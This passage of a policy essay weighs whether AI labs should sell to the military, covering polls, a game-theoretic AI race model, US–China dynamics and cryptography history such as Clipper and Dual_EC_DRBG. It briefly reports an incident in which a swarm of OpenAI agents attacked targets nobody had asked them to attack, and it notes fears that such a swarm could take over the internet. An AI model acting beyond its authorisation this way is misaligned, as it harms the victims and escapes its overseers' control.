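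Khlaaf and West are less convincing when they reject human performance as a benchmark. If analysts with a model mistake fewer schools for barracks than analysts without one, that matters a great deal to the people in the schools. Khlaaf and West reply that AI fails in unfamiliar and unpredictable ways, so an average can mislead. For instance, a model might repeat one mistake across hundreds of targets before anybody notices. This is a reason to test for such failures as well as compare averages.

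### Whether careful suppliers set a minimum standard

Supporters of participation expect careful suppliers to have the opposite effect. In their view, a careful lab negotiates limits into its contract, the agency learns to work within them, and rivals have to accept the same limits or look reckless. If they are right, later contracts should contain those limits, even contracts with companies that would never have asked for them.

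Anthropic's two red lines, on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, became the standard list of things AI companies say they will not support. OpenAI adopted both, and Google's agreement with the Pentagon mentions both. The Pentagon already had a policy on autonomous weapons, so that subject might have come up anyway. But Anthropic is probably part of the reason a contract would include a clause about surveillance of Americans.

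However, the limits weakened as they spread. Anthropic's were flat prohibitions, whereas OpenAI's are tied to existing law and policy, and Google has no right to veto lawful operations. If careful suppliers had set a minimum standard, companies should still have been able to enforce it after Anthropic left.

OpenAI tried to create such a standard by asking that every lab get the same terms, but the Pentagon mentioned only "lawful operational use" when it announced the May agreements. The unpublished contracts might still include OpenAI's terms, since those terms also allow all lawful uses. But there is little pressure on anyone to meet a standard that outsiders can't see. According to Fudan University's analysis, buying from many vendors also weakens each company's ability to enforce its own rules, because the Pentagon can send a task to whichever model permits it.

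Limits that depend on Pentagon policy can also change when the policy changes. In May Emil Michael told senators that the policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", citing new capabilities, new threats and lessons from Iran. He could have meant stricter rules or looser ones. The administration had asked to raise the budget of the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion.

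### What the public thinks

Military AI has not become ordinary to the public, since many people still object to it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March survey in which live telephone interviewers asked 1,397 adults, "Do you support or oppose the military using AI to select military targets?" Overall, 36% supported it and 51% opposed it, with opposition reaching 69% among the youngest adults. Opinion was almost evenly divided on the military using AI "in surveillance for security purposes", with 45% in favour and 44% against.

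Americans are more likely to support developing AI weapons if other countries have done so first. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* describes a Gallup survey in which 39% supported and 48% opposed the United States developing autonomous weapons that use AI. When respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first, 53% were in support and 32% were opposed. Gallup questioned 3,128 adults in April and May 2025 (Axios, *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, 2025), well before the dispute over Claude.

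Several pollsters then asked about the dispute itself. ITIF, a technology think tank, commissioned *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a survey conducted two days before Anthropic's deadline. Three more polls followed in early March: the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) for ARI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards; a YouGov poll (2026) for The Economist; and Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026).

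| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, 25 February | 1,976 adults | May AI companies ban uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, or must they give the military full access? | May restrict 53%, full access 29% |
| ARI, 6–8 March | 2,200 adults | If a company refuses to allow those two uses, "what should the U.S. government do?" | Negotiate 41%, ban the company 16%, require it to allow them 12%, not sure 31% |
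| YouGov, 6–9 March | 1,563 adult citizens | May companies restrict military use of their tools, or may the military use them as it wants? | Companies 44%, military 25% |
| Change Research, 8–12 March | 1,541 registered voters | Do you side with Anthropic or with Hegseth? | Anthropic 47%, Hegseth 31%, not sure 21% |

The table paraphrases every question except ARI's. In all four polls, more people supported company limits than forcing companies to drop them, but the size of the lead depends on the wording. Change Research also asked, without naming anyone, what should happen if a company objects to certain military uses. Only 17% said the military should be able to use the technology regardless. Nearly twice as many sided with Hegseth when the question named him, described his view that companies have a duty to support national defence, and left out the compromise option.

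A later survey shows how easily a question can give the opposite impression. YouGov's *Technology and Society* (2026) asked people whether they agreed with statements that Palantir had posted online. One was that AI weapons will certainly be built and that the question "is who will build them and for what purpose", which is close to the first premise of the case for selling. Of the respondents, 60% agreed with the statement and 12% disagreed. Someone can accept the prediction and still oppose the weapons, and the survey offered no competing statement.

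The polls can't show whether sales by safety-focused labs changed anyone's mind about military AI, because they all date from after the sales began and none repeats an earlier question. A better test would be to tell a randomly chosen half of respondents that a safety-focused company supplies the military, and then ask everyone the same question about military AI.

### Whether refusing in public changes more

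Anthropic's two limits drew little public attention until it refused to give them up. Quiet participation had produced nothing comparable to the political response that followed. A bipartisan group of former defence and intelligence officials asked Congress to investigate the blacklisting of the company (ARI, 2026). Senators began trying to restrict the Pentagon's use of AI, although *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) found important gaps in the protection of civilians.

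Publicity also made the question more partisan. In YouGov's poll, Democrats favoured letting companies restrict military use by 64% to 10%, while Republicans sided with the military by 47% to 24%. Before Trump's order, ITIF had found that 43% of Republicans would let companies impose limits. Part of the drop from 43% to 24% may come from differences in the questions' wording, but voters often adopt the views of a president from their own party. Any company will find it difficult to defend a limit that the governing party regards as an insult to the armed forces.

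The penalty may matter more than the publicity, because other suppliers will probably pay more attention to Anthropic's blacklisting than to the polls.

Critics of Anthropic's refusal pointed to its earlier sales to the Pentagon. Sanders and Schneier called Amodei's stand "primarily posturing", arguing that Anthropic knew what it was getting into when it signed with Palantir and the Pentagon. They wanted people to rely on new laws rather than on a company's conscience. One voter told Change Research that after accepting $200 million, Anthropic could not say how the military should use its technology. But Anthropic's Pentagon policy had contained both limits from the start. A company could better answer that complaint if it published its limits on the day it signed.

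## Whether participation speeds up a military AI race

Selling AI to the Pentagon could speed up two races, one between AI companies for contracts and one between states for military advantage. A company might drop its limits or rush its tests to win a contract, and a government might put an unreliable system into service because it fears that an enemy will do so first. Racing here means giving up caution for speed because a rival might get ahead, so it excludes competitors that move quickly without cutting corners.

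A sale can affect the race between American labs without affecting the race between the United States and China, or the reverse. When OpenAI signed the deal that Anthropic had refused, competition between companies weakened the terms, but the Pentagon ended up with roughly the AI it had before, so China had little new reason to hurry. If all the American labs sold under the same strict limits, they would not undercut each other, but the American military would grow stronger and China might respond.

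### A model of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to study several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

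A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In an example with e = 1 and μ = 1, team A has a capability of 0.7, team B has 0.5, and both choose a safety level of 0.5. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so A wins by 0.2 to 0, with a 50% chance of disaster. B could have won by cutting its safety level to 0.2, which would have raised its score to 0.3 and the chance of disaster to 80%.

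How much safety the teams give up depends on what they know. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both settle on a safety level of 0.5. A team that then cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.005. But it already wins half the time, and each win is now 0.01 more likely to end in disaster, so it also loses 0.005. Neither team can do better by changing its safety level alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. With n teams, the equilibrium safety level is s = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

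Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Those formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Case | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
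| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less hostility always reduces the danger. So does a higher μ, because a team then gains relatively little by skimping on safety. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge of teams' capabilities increases the danger. When all capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety level to its lead over the second team divided by e. With e = 1, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.2, and a lead of 0.6 allows 0.6. If the leader chose a higher level, the rival could overtake it by taking more risk. People who say that a lead would give democracies time to be cautious are making much the same point.

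### What the race model leaves out

The race in the model ends with one winner. The Pentagon, by contrast, signed agreements with eight companies in May 2026, and a company that loses one contract can bid for the next. Competition between armies has no set end either. An army with the second-best AI will still use it, so a disaster could come from that system as well as from the leader's.

The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. In military systems, precautions may help a team win, because a targeting program that picks the wrong building wastes a missile. Khlaaf and West argue that adopting AI with lowered safety standards could put the United States at a disadvantage against China, since an enemy could exploit the flaws. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, also suggested that developers have to be safe in some respects for their product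 to work. But a buyer has much less reason to demand precautions that protect only other people, such as limits on surveillance.

In a race between companies, a supplier is one of the model's teams, so its entry increases the number of teams. In a race between states, it makes one team more capable, which could widen that state's lead or help it catch up. The model can't show how the other state would react, because it assumes that hostility is fixed and capability is determined by chance.

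### When defence looks like a threat

A state that arms only to protect itself can still frighten its neighbours. They can't be sure of its intentions, so they arm too, and everyone may end up less safe. This is the security dilemma, and it can happen even if nobody wants a war. It is worst when the same equipment serves for attack and defence and the other side can't inspect how it is used. Military language models meet both conditions. A model that finds security flaws in American software can also find them in Chinese software, and the Pentagon runs its most sensitive models on secret networks.

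*Some Comments on Recent AI Safety Developments* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, applied this reasoning to the labs two days after Anthropic announced its partnership with Palantir. It compared the new arrangements to a one-way mirror, because agencies can use everything that AI companies develop in public, but the public can't see what the agencies do with it. It said other great powers will "make their own estimations". The author thought other countries would respond even if the American agencies cancelled the deals the next day.

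Secrecy makes teams safer in the race model, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that it can also make trust harder to build. For military AI the damage to trust probably matters more, because China can already judge American models fairly well from their public versions but can't see whether the Pentagon is using them to summarise reports or to plan an attack.

A sale could backfire under the formula for the leading team's safety level, which divides the team's lead by hostility, e. Suppose the United States leads by 0.30 and e is 0.5, which gives a safety level of 0.60. If new military AI widens the lead to 0.33 but raises e to 0.6, the safety level falls to 0.55. The leader becomes less cautious because hostility grew by a fifth and the lead by only a tenth. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much hostility a real contract causes.

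A very large lead could be dangerous in another way. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that democracies need enough AI to deter an attack, but warns that an overwhelming American advantage might look to China like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics said that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to human-level AI might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also links Washington's winner-takes-all view of AI to a higher risk of conflict, possibly over Taiwan.

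### Amodei's case for a democratic lead

Dario Amodei thinks the greater danger is that China catches up. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that, in a January 2026 essay, he argued against giving China's AI industry a "giant boost" during the critical next few years. He also wanted guardrails for everyone, including the "good" actors gaining the power to keep "bad" ones in check.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, says that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in AI capabilities. It argues that such a lead would deter aggression and give democracies "breathing room" to set the rules. It warns that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also expects China to be more willing to discuss safety if the American lead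 is large.

Deterrence is a much stronger reason for military sales than breathing room is. Deterrence depends on what the armed forces can do, so supplying them contributes directly. Breathing room comes from American models' lead over Chinese ones. Pentagon contracts hardly affect that lead, because defence revenue is a small part of what the big labs earn. Anthropic's plan for widening it relies mainly on restricting China's access to advanced chips and to the outputs of American models. A lab could support these restrictions without selling anything to the military.

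Even for deterrence, a better model is only part of what an army needs. Bauschard points out that drones also require factories, minerals, energy and trained people, and that one country could have the best models while another had the stronger robotics industry. Anthropic similarly lists adoption as a separate front on which China could make up for weaker models. This is probably the best argument for supplying the Pentagon, because better models don't deter adversaries if soldiers can't use them.

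### Spending the lead on caution

If a lead is supposed to buy time for safety, the leader has to be willing to use the time. Amodei proposed doing so in September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

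1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. The other two depend on competitors and governments, so they are weaker evidence that Anthropic would give up its own lead.

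Another problem with the proposal is that the American lead may be too short. Amodei thought that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. By Bauschard's account, he also held that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because otherwise Chinese projects might overtake them. In May, Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months".

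Amodei wants to widen the lead over China by denying it chips and computing power. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes him as saying that these measures could widen it significantly "over the next 3-5 years". But he also worried that within 6 to 12 months a badly behaved swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. If his dates are right, much of the extra lead would come too late to help with that danger.

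Critics drew opposite conclusions. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research first, to buy time and show China that the offer was serious, and resume only if China was determined to race. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) objects to any slowdown.

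Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's May paper, which warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. If there is no finish line, being first matters less than being ahead at particular moments, and a democracy could fall behind for a few months and recover. Amodei may think a few months would be decisive once AI can improve itself, but that belief makes a close race even more dangerous. He also admits that a leading lab "accelerates the field", although he thinks the good example it sets makes up for this.

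So far, military sales have not ended cooperation between the United States and China. In September 2026, almost two years after Anthropic's deal with Palantir, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The two governments also planned a dialogue on AI that month, and the Center for American Progress urged them to discuss slowing development. These plans are evidence against the idea that the labs' contracts had already made an all-out race unavoidable, though planning talks is much easier than agreeing on limits.

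### What China's military was already buying

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) was buying AI years before American language model companies openly sought military work. *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*, published by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, contains 343 notices of AI contracts that the PLA and state-owned defence companies awarded between April and November 2020. OpenAI kept its general ban on military use until January 2024.

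The PLA's early purchases were partly a response to American strength. CSET found that the PLA was investing in ways to jam and blind American sensor and information networks, which Chinese military leaders considered especially vulnerable. The purchases were not a response to chatbots, since the Pentagon had begun Project Maven in 2017 and both militaries had AI programmes well before Claude or ChatGPT existed.

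Two more recent studies cover the period from January 2023 to December 2024. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from September 2025, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts. Of the 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract, 338 had won two or more. Eleven of the top 15 were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. In CSET's earlier study, most suppliers were private technology companies. Both findings could be true if many private firms win a contract or two while the state's long-standing suppliers win the most.

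*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of the PLA's published requests rather than its purchases. The Decoder reported that the PLA asked for drone swarms, tools for making deepfakes and systems that make decisions on their own, among other things. The requests don't prove that anyone delivered a working product, but their wide range is hard to explain as a reaction to one American company.

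Both studies stop at the end of 2024, a few weeks after Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced their partnership and before the Pentagon began using Claude Gov. They show that China's programmes did not depend on the labs' defence deals, but not whether those deals later sped the programmes up. Notices from 2025 and 2026 would be a better test, especially if requests for language models rose faster than requests for other kinds of AI. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of Pentagon contracts from that of DeepSeek's success in early 2025, which gave the PLA a capable Chinese model to buy. According to Anthropic, the PLA already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks.

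American technology, such as Meta's downloadable Llama models, has also helped the PLA more directly. CSET found that the PLA seeks advanced chips designed in the United States and uses language models trained on American hardware. For a company worried about Chinese military AI, decisions about chips and open models may therefore matter more than whether to sell to the Pentagon.

Chinese officials pay attention to the American labs. Two days after Amodei published his September essay, China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Stan wrote that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen, told the state-run Global Times that portraying AI as decisive for national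 security turns an AI company into "strategic infrastructure".

The ministry was reacting to proposed restrictions on China, not to the Pentagon's use of Claude. Its statement is therefore evidence that openly trying to widen the American lead causes resentment. That is relevant to Amodei's case, but it is little evidence about the effects of defence contracts. Officials in Beijing also have an interest in making American export controls look aggressive, whatever they privately think of them.

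The American side of the cycle is easier to document. In its recommendations, CSET cites China's fast purchasing as a reason for the United States to reform its own procurement and adopt AI responsibly. According to The Decoder, the CSET researchers also think slow procurement and conflicts with companies such as Anthropic are weakening the American position. Chinese purchases have thus become an argument for more American ones, and Chinese planners could easily cite American purchases in the same way.

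### How much one supplier changes

In the race between companies, a new competitor matters most when there are few others. In the race model, with e = 1, μ = 1 and teams that know nothing about capabilities, adding a second team raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 50%, while adding an eighth raises it from about 86% to 88%. These percentages don't describe real contracts, but the pattern probably applies to them. Anthropic's entry in 2024 could have changed how labs competed for military work. A lab that joins now would add little pressure because the Pentagon can already choose between OpenAI, Google and xAI.

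The effect on China depends on how much sooner the American military gets a capability because of one supplier, since Chinese planners care what the Pentagon can do and little about which company supplies it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab's sale brings some use of AI forward by a year, and that the PLA speeds up by one month for every four months the Americans gain. The sale then speeds up the PLA by three months. If a rival lab would have supplied a comparable model a month later, the sale speeds up the PLA by only about a week, but it also adds only about a month of extra deterrence.

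A careful supplier might still slow the race if its limits reassured China, but China has little reason to trust contract limits that even Anthropic could not check. A published law or an agreement with inspections would be more convincing.

A single supplier could matter much more if no other lab could match its model. When Anthropic released Mythos to selected partners for defensive work in April 2026, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun. Building such a model can alarm a rival state before the lab sells anything to the military, and refusing a Pentagon contract afterwards might do little to calm that state.

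## What cooperation and refusal achieved in cryptography

It may take years to see how the labs' defence contracts affect norms and rival states. In cryptography, the science of keeping messages secret, companies and researchers have faced comparable requests from the National Security Agency (NSA) since the 1970s, and most of the outcomes are now public.

Many of the best cryptographers were civilians at companies and universities, as many AI researchers are today. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had secret techniques that these civilians lacked. Government purchases could also make a product succeed. Banks, phone users and foreign ministries relied on the same products, so a concession to the NSA affected many people who had no part in the deal.

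### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, began looking for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. IBM offered one that grew out of its work on cash machines. The Bureau asked the NSA to help evaluate the cipher, and in 1977 adopted it as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES.

A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key. An attacker can always try every possible key (brute force), so a good cipher needs a very large number of keys and no mathematical shortcut that avoids trying them all.

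DES was remarkably resistant to shortcuts. Coppersmith (1994), one of the cipher's designers, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the IBM team had known since 1974 about a method now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has the target machine encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the difference changes. The key cancels out of the comparison at the points where the cipher mixes it in, so some patterns of change are predictable. IBM designed DES's substitution tables so that a pattern would get through each table it disturbed at most a quarter of the time, which meant that a pattern that had to get through ten of them would succeed at most about once in a million attempts.

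Academic researchers published the method only around 1990. Their attack on DES needed about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ messages chosen by the attacker, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

The key was the weak part. By one widely repeated account, IBM wanted 64 bits and the NSA wanted 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit doubles the number of keys, so losing eight bits made brute force 2⁸, or 256, times easier. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tried about 90 billion keys a second and found a DES key in 56 hours. At that speed, a search of every key would take:

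| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 52 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 years |

If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every 18 months, eight more bits in a key add about 12 years of protection. A rich government could have broken DES well before 1998. At a workshop in 1976, one scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try every key in a day. The same machine would have needed more than eight months to try every 64-bit key.

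The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) cleared the agency of tampering with the design. The committee found that the NSA had convinced IBM a shorter key was enough and had "indirectly assisted" with the substitution tables, but that IBM made the decisions. Most scientists it consulted thought DES would be secure enough for five to ten years, but people used it for much longer. An NSA evaluator quoted in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) said his colleagues had not expected it to last, so nobody had provided for a longer key. Users later got around the short key by encrypting three times with two keys, which took three times the computation.

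IBM gave up eight bits of key length and its freedom to explain the design, and in return its cipher became the federal standard. The public got a cipher that ordinary criminals could not break for about two decades, although a well-funded intelligence agency probably could. The secrecy also left civilian designers elsewhere unaware for some 15 years that they had to defend against differential cryptanalysis, which works against many ciphers. It led many people to suspect that IBM was hiding a trapdoor, although according to Coppersmith IBM was hiding the cipher's resistance to that attack.

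How much of that strength the NSA contributed is uncertain, since IBM's team already knew about the attack. IBM might also have kept the longer key if it had insisted. The Bureau's first request for ciphers drew few responses, and the Bureau judged IBM's cipher the best of those submitted, so in the bargaining model IBM had a large advantage over the next supplier. But IBM told the Senate committee that 56 bits were more than adequate for commercial use, which suggests it didn't ask to keep the longer key.

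### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments, which trusted it partly because Switzerland was neutral. In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF, citing a classified CIA history, revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies had its engineers build machines whose messages they could read. The Germans left in 1993, and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

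Its founder, Boris Hagelin, had started with a much smaller favour, agreeing with American codebreakers in the 1950s to keep his best machines from certain countries. The arrangement gradually grew closer and more lucrative. Each step made the next one easier, until the company's main purpose was to deceive its own customers.

Most employees didn't know the machines were rigged. One engineer lost his job after he fixed machines for Syria, whose messages the agencies wanted to keep reading. In 1992 Iran arrested a salesman, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying, though nobody had told him about the rigging.

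The United States and its allies gained a great deal of intelligence. According to the CIA history, roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that NSA codebreakers read in the 1980s were encrypted on Crypto's machines. Americans read Iranian messages during the hostage crisis of 1979 and passed Argentine ones to Britain during the Falklands War. People who approve of those uses can count them as benefits to the public in those countries. But customers paid for protection they didn't get. The Soviet Union and China, the most important targets, never bought the machines.

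Without Crypto AG, many of those governments would have bought machines from another firm or built their own, and some of those machines would have been secure. This reverses the careful supplier's argument. The agencies wanted a trusted company in the market so that buyers would not go to an honest one, and Crypto AG was useful to them because buyers trusted it. A company's reputation for care is therefore poor evidence about a product that customers can't inspect.

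### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a chip for encrypting phone calls. The NSA had designed it with an 80-bit key, so a brute-force search would take about 17 million times as many guesses as for DES. But the government would keep a copy of each chip's own key, split between two agencies, so that investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen in.

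The administration presented this as a compromise in which the public would get strong encryption and the police could still tap phones. AT&T agreed to put the chip in a phone device. Most of the industry, civil liberties groups and many academic cryptographers opposed it. RSA Security, a leading encryption company, campaigned under the slogan "Sink Clipper!" In a 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80% of Americans opposed the chip after pollsters described it to them.

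Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, then found a flaw. Each call carried a data field that let investigators identify the chip and recover the call's key, and the receiving chip checked this field with a 16-bit code. A caller could try random fields until one passed, which took about 65,536 (2¹⁶) attempts. The call would still get the chip's strong encryption, but investigators could not recover its key. Few customers besides the government bought the phones, and the project had ended by 1996.

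AT&T accepted Clipper, but no decision by AT&T alone could have determined whether it succeeded. Clipper could serve its purpose only if most people who encrypted their calls used it, so everyone who declined to buy a Clipper device contributed to the refusal. The Pentagon, by contrast, needs only one good supplier willing to accept its terms.

They also had alternatives to Clipper. Phil Zimmermann had released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991. Companies abroad sold products based on DES, and anyone could study the methods behind them, whereas the NSA kept Clipper's cipher secret. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a chip when the American government held its keys.

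Few people in 1993 were willing to pay extra to encrypt phone calls, so Clipper might well have failed even if nobody had campaigned against it. The campaign probably had more influence on what happened next. Officials could have tried to make key-holding compulsory, and they did propose new versions of it for several years, but Congress never passed one.

Refusal also left users overseas with weaker encryption. American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and the government relaxed its export limits for products that let it recover the keys. Companies that refused to provide this access could generally export mass-market software only with 40-bit keys, which the 1998 machine could have searched in about 12 seconds. The government dropped most of these limits in 2000.

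### Dual_EC_DRBG

After losing the public argument over Clipper, the NSA worked on encryption in private. Computers make secret keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST, the successor to the National Bureau of Standards, approved four random-number generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which came from the NSA.

The generator depends on two published constants, P and Q. It holds a secret number, s, and at each step multiplies s by Q to produce its output and by P to produce its next secret number. Suppose P is 15, Q is 5 and s is 7. The output is 7 × 5 = 35, and the next secret number is 7 × 15 = 105. Someone who knows that P is 3 times Q can multiply the output by 3 to get the next secret number, 105, and then predict everything the generator will produce.

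With ordinary numbers, anyone could find the multiplier 3 by dividing 15 by 5. In the real generator, P and Q are points on an elliptic curve, where multiplying was easy but nobody had a practical way to divide. Whoever chose the constants could have started with Q and a secret multiplier, d, calculated P = d × Q, and kept d. Nobody else could have told that they had done this. The real generator also dropped 16 bits of each output, but an attacker could try all 65,536 possibilities.

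Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007. They did not accuse the NSA of keeping d, and there is still no public proof that it did. But the agency had supplied the constants without explaining how it chose them, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 described a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. The New York Times reported that the documents appeared to confirm the suspicion.

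RSA Security had made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in its widely used BSAFE software in 2004. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the company $10 million under the contract that set this default, more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous year. RSA denied knowingly putting a flawed generator in its products and said it had regarded the NSA as a trusted partner in strengthening encryption. That could be true, in which case RSA's trust let the agency get what it had failed to get from a defiant supplier ten years earlier.

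The public got almost nothing from this deal. Dual_EC_DRBG was much slower than the alternatives, and Microsoft included it in Windows without making it the default. RSA would very probably have chosen another generator if the NSA had not paid. "Someone else would do it" would have been a poor excuse, because rivals were not lining up to make the same choice.

NIST advised against the generator in September 2013, withdrew it from its draft guidance the following April and removed it formally in 2015. By then the generator had done further damage at Juniper, a maker of network equipment, which had used it with a constant of its own. In 2012 intruders changed that constant in Juniper's code, apparently so that they could use the back door themselves to read customers' traffic. Juniper discovered the change only in 2015.

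### The labs and the NSA in December 2026

In 2026 AI companies knew of attacks that the public did not, as IBM's team had half a century earlier. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

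The NSA had already acted on the findings. In a notice of 2 December, it told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography and credited AI companies with disclosing the problem (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Companies including Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined the call. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own moves forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

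In exchange for this cooperation, the labs got a say in when the announcement was made, and the public was warned. The labs restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). That paper describes new attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack threatened a system in use, which is a good reason to treat them differently from the later findings.

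The labs may have given up more than they announced. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, and that Anthropic had done so since October (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, carried by Geo News, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration asked for a pause but that it was unclear whether every lab complied. The joint statement does not mention a pause. On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing technology and said it was protecting the companies from foreign spies (*US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, The Straits Times, 2026), but it did not say whether it had asked for a pause (*NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, DiMolfetta, 2026).

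Reuters' sources said the NSA was also considering stricter rules, which might require security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency a first look at significant findings. That would create a conflict of interest, because an agency that breaks codes can exploit a weakness until others fix it. In December the NSA told everyone to replace the vulnerable systems, which counts in its favour, but Dual_EC_DRBG is a reason not to rely on it to do so every time.

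Altman said the government was right to decide how such work is done and "who sees what when". Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer whose company sells encryption products, took a different position in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few labs. The security expert Christopher Soghoian made the same objection to the NSA's proposals, telling Reuters that foreign companies would do the work Americans could not.

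This is the displacement argument again, and it is strong here because one of the cited sources estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. But a pause could still help if the main danger is theft, since spies can't steal results that don't exist yet. VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the labs' work.

Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, was more worried about his own field. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) argues that restrictions on AI models could give the NSA the control over academic cryptography it has sought for half a century. On 8 December Anthropic barred all customers from using Claude to find new ways to break widely used cryptography. It expected its safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions with its Opus models, but admitted they might block legitimate work, including the design of new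 ciphers and some number theory. Those sessions could still involve a large share of the world's academic cryptographers.

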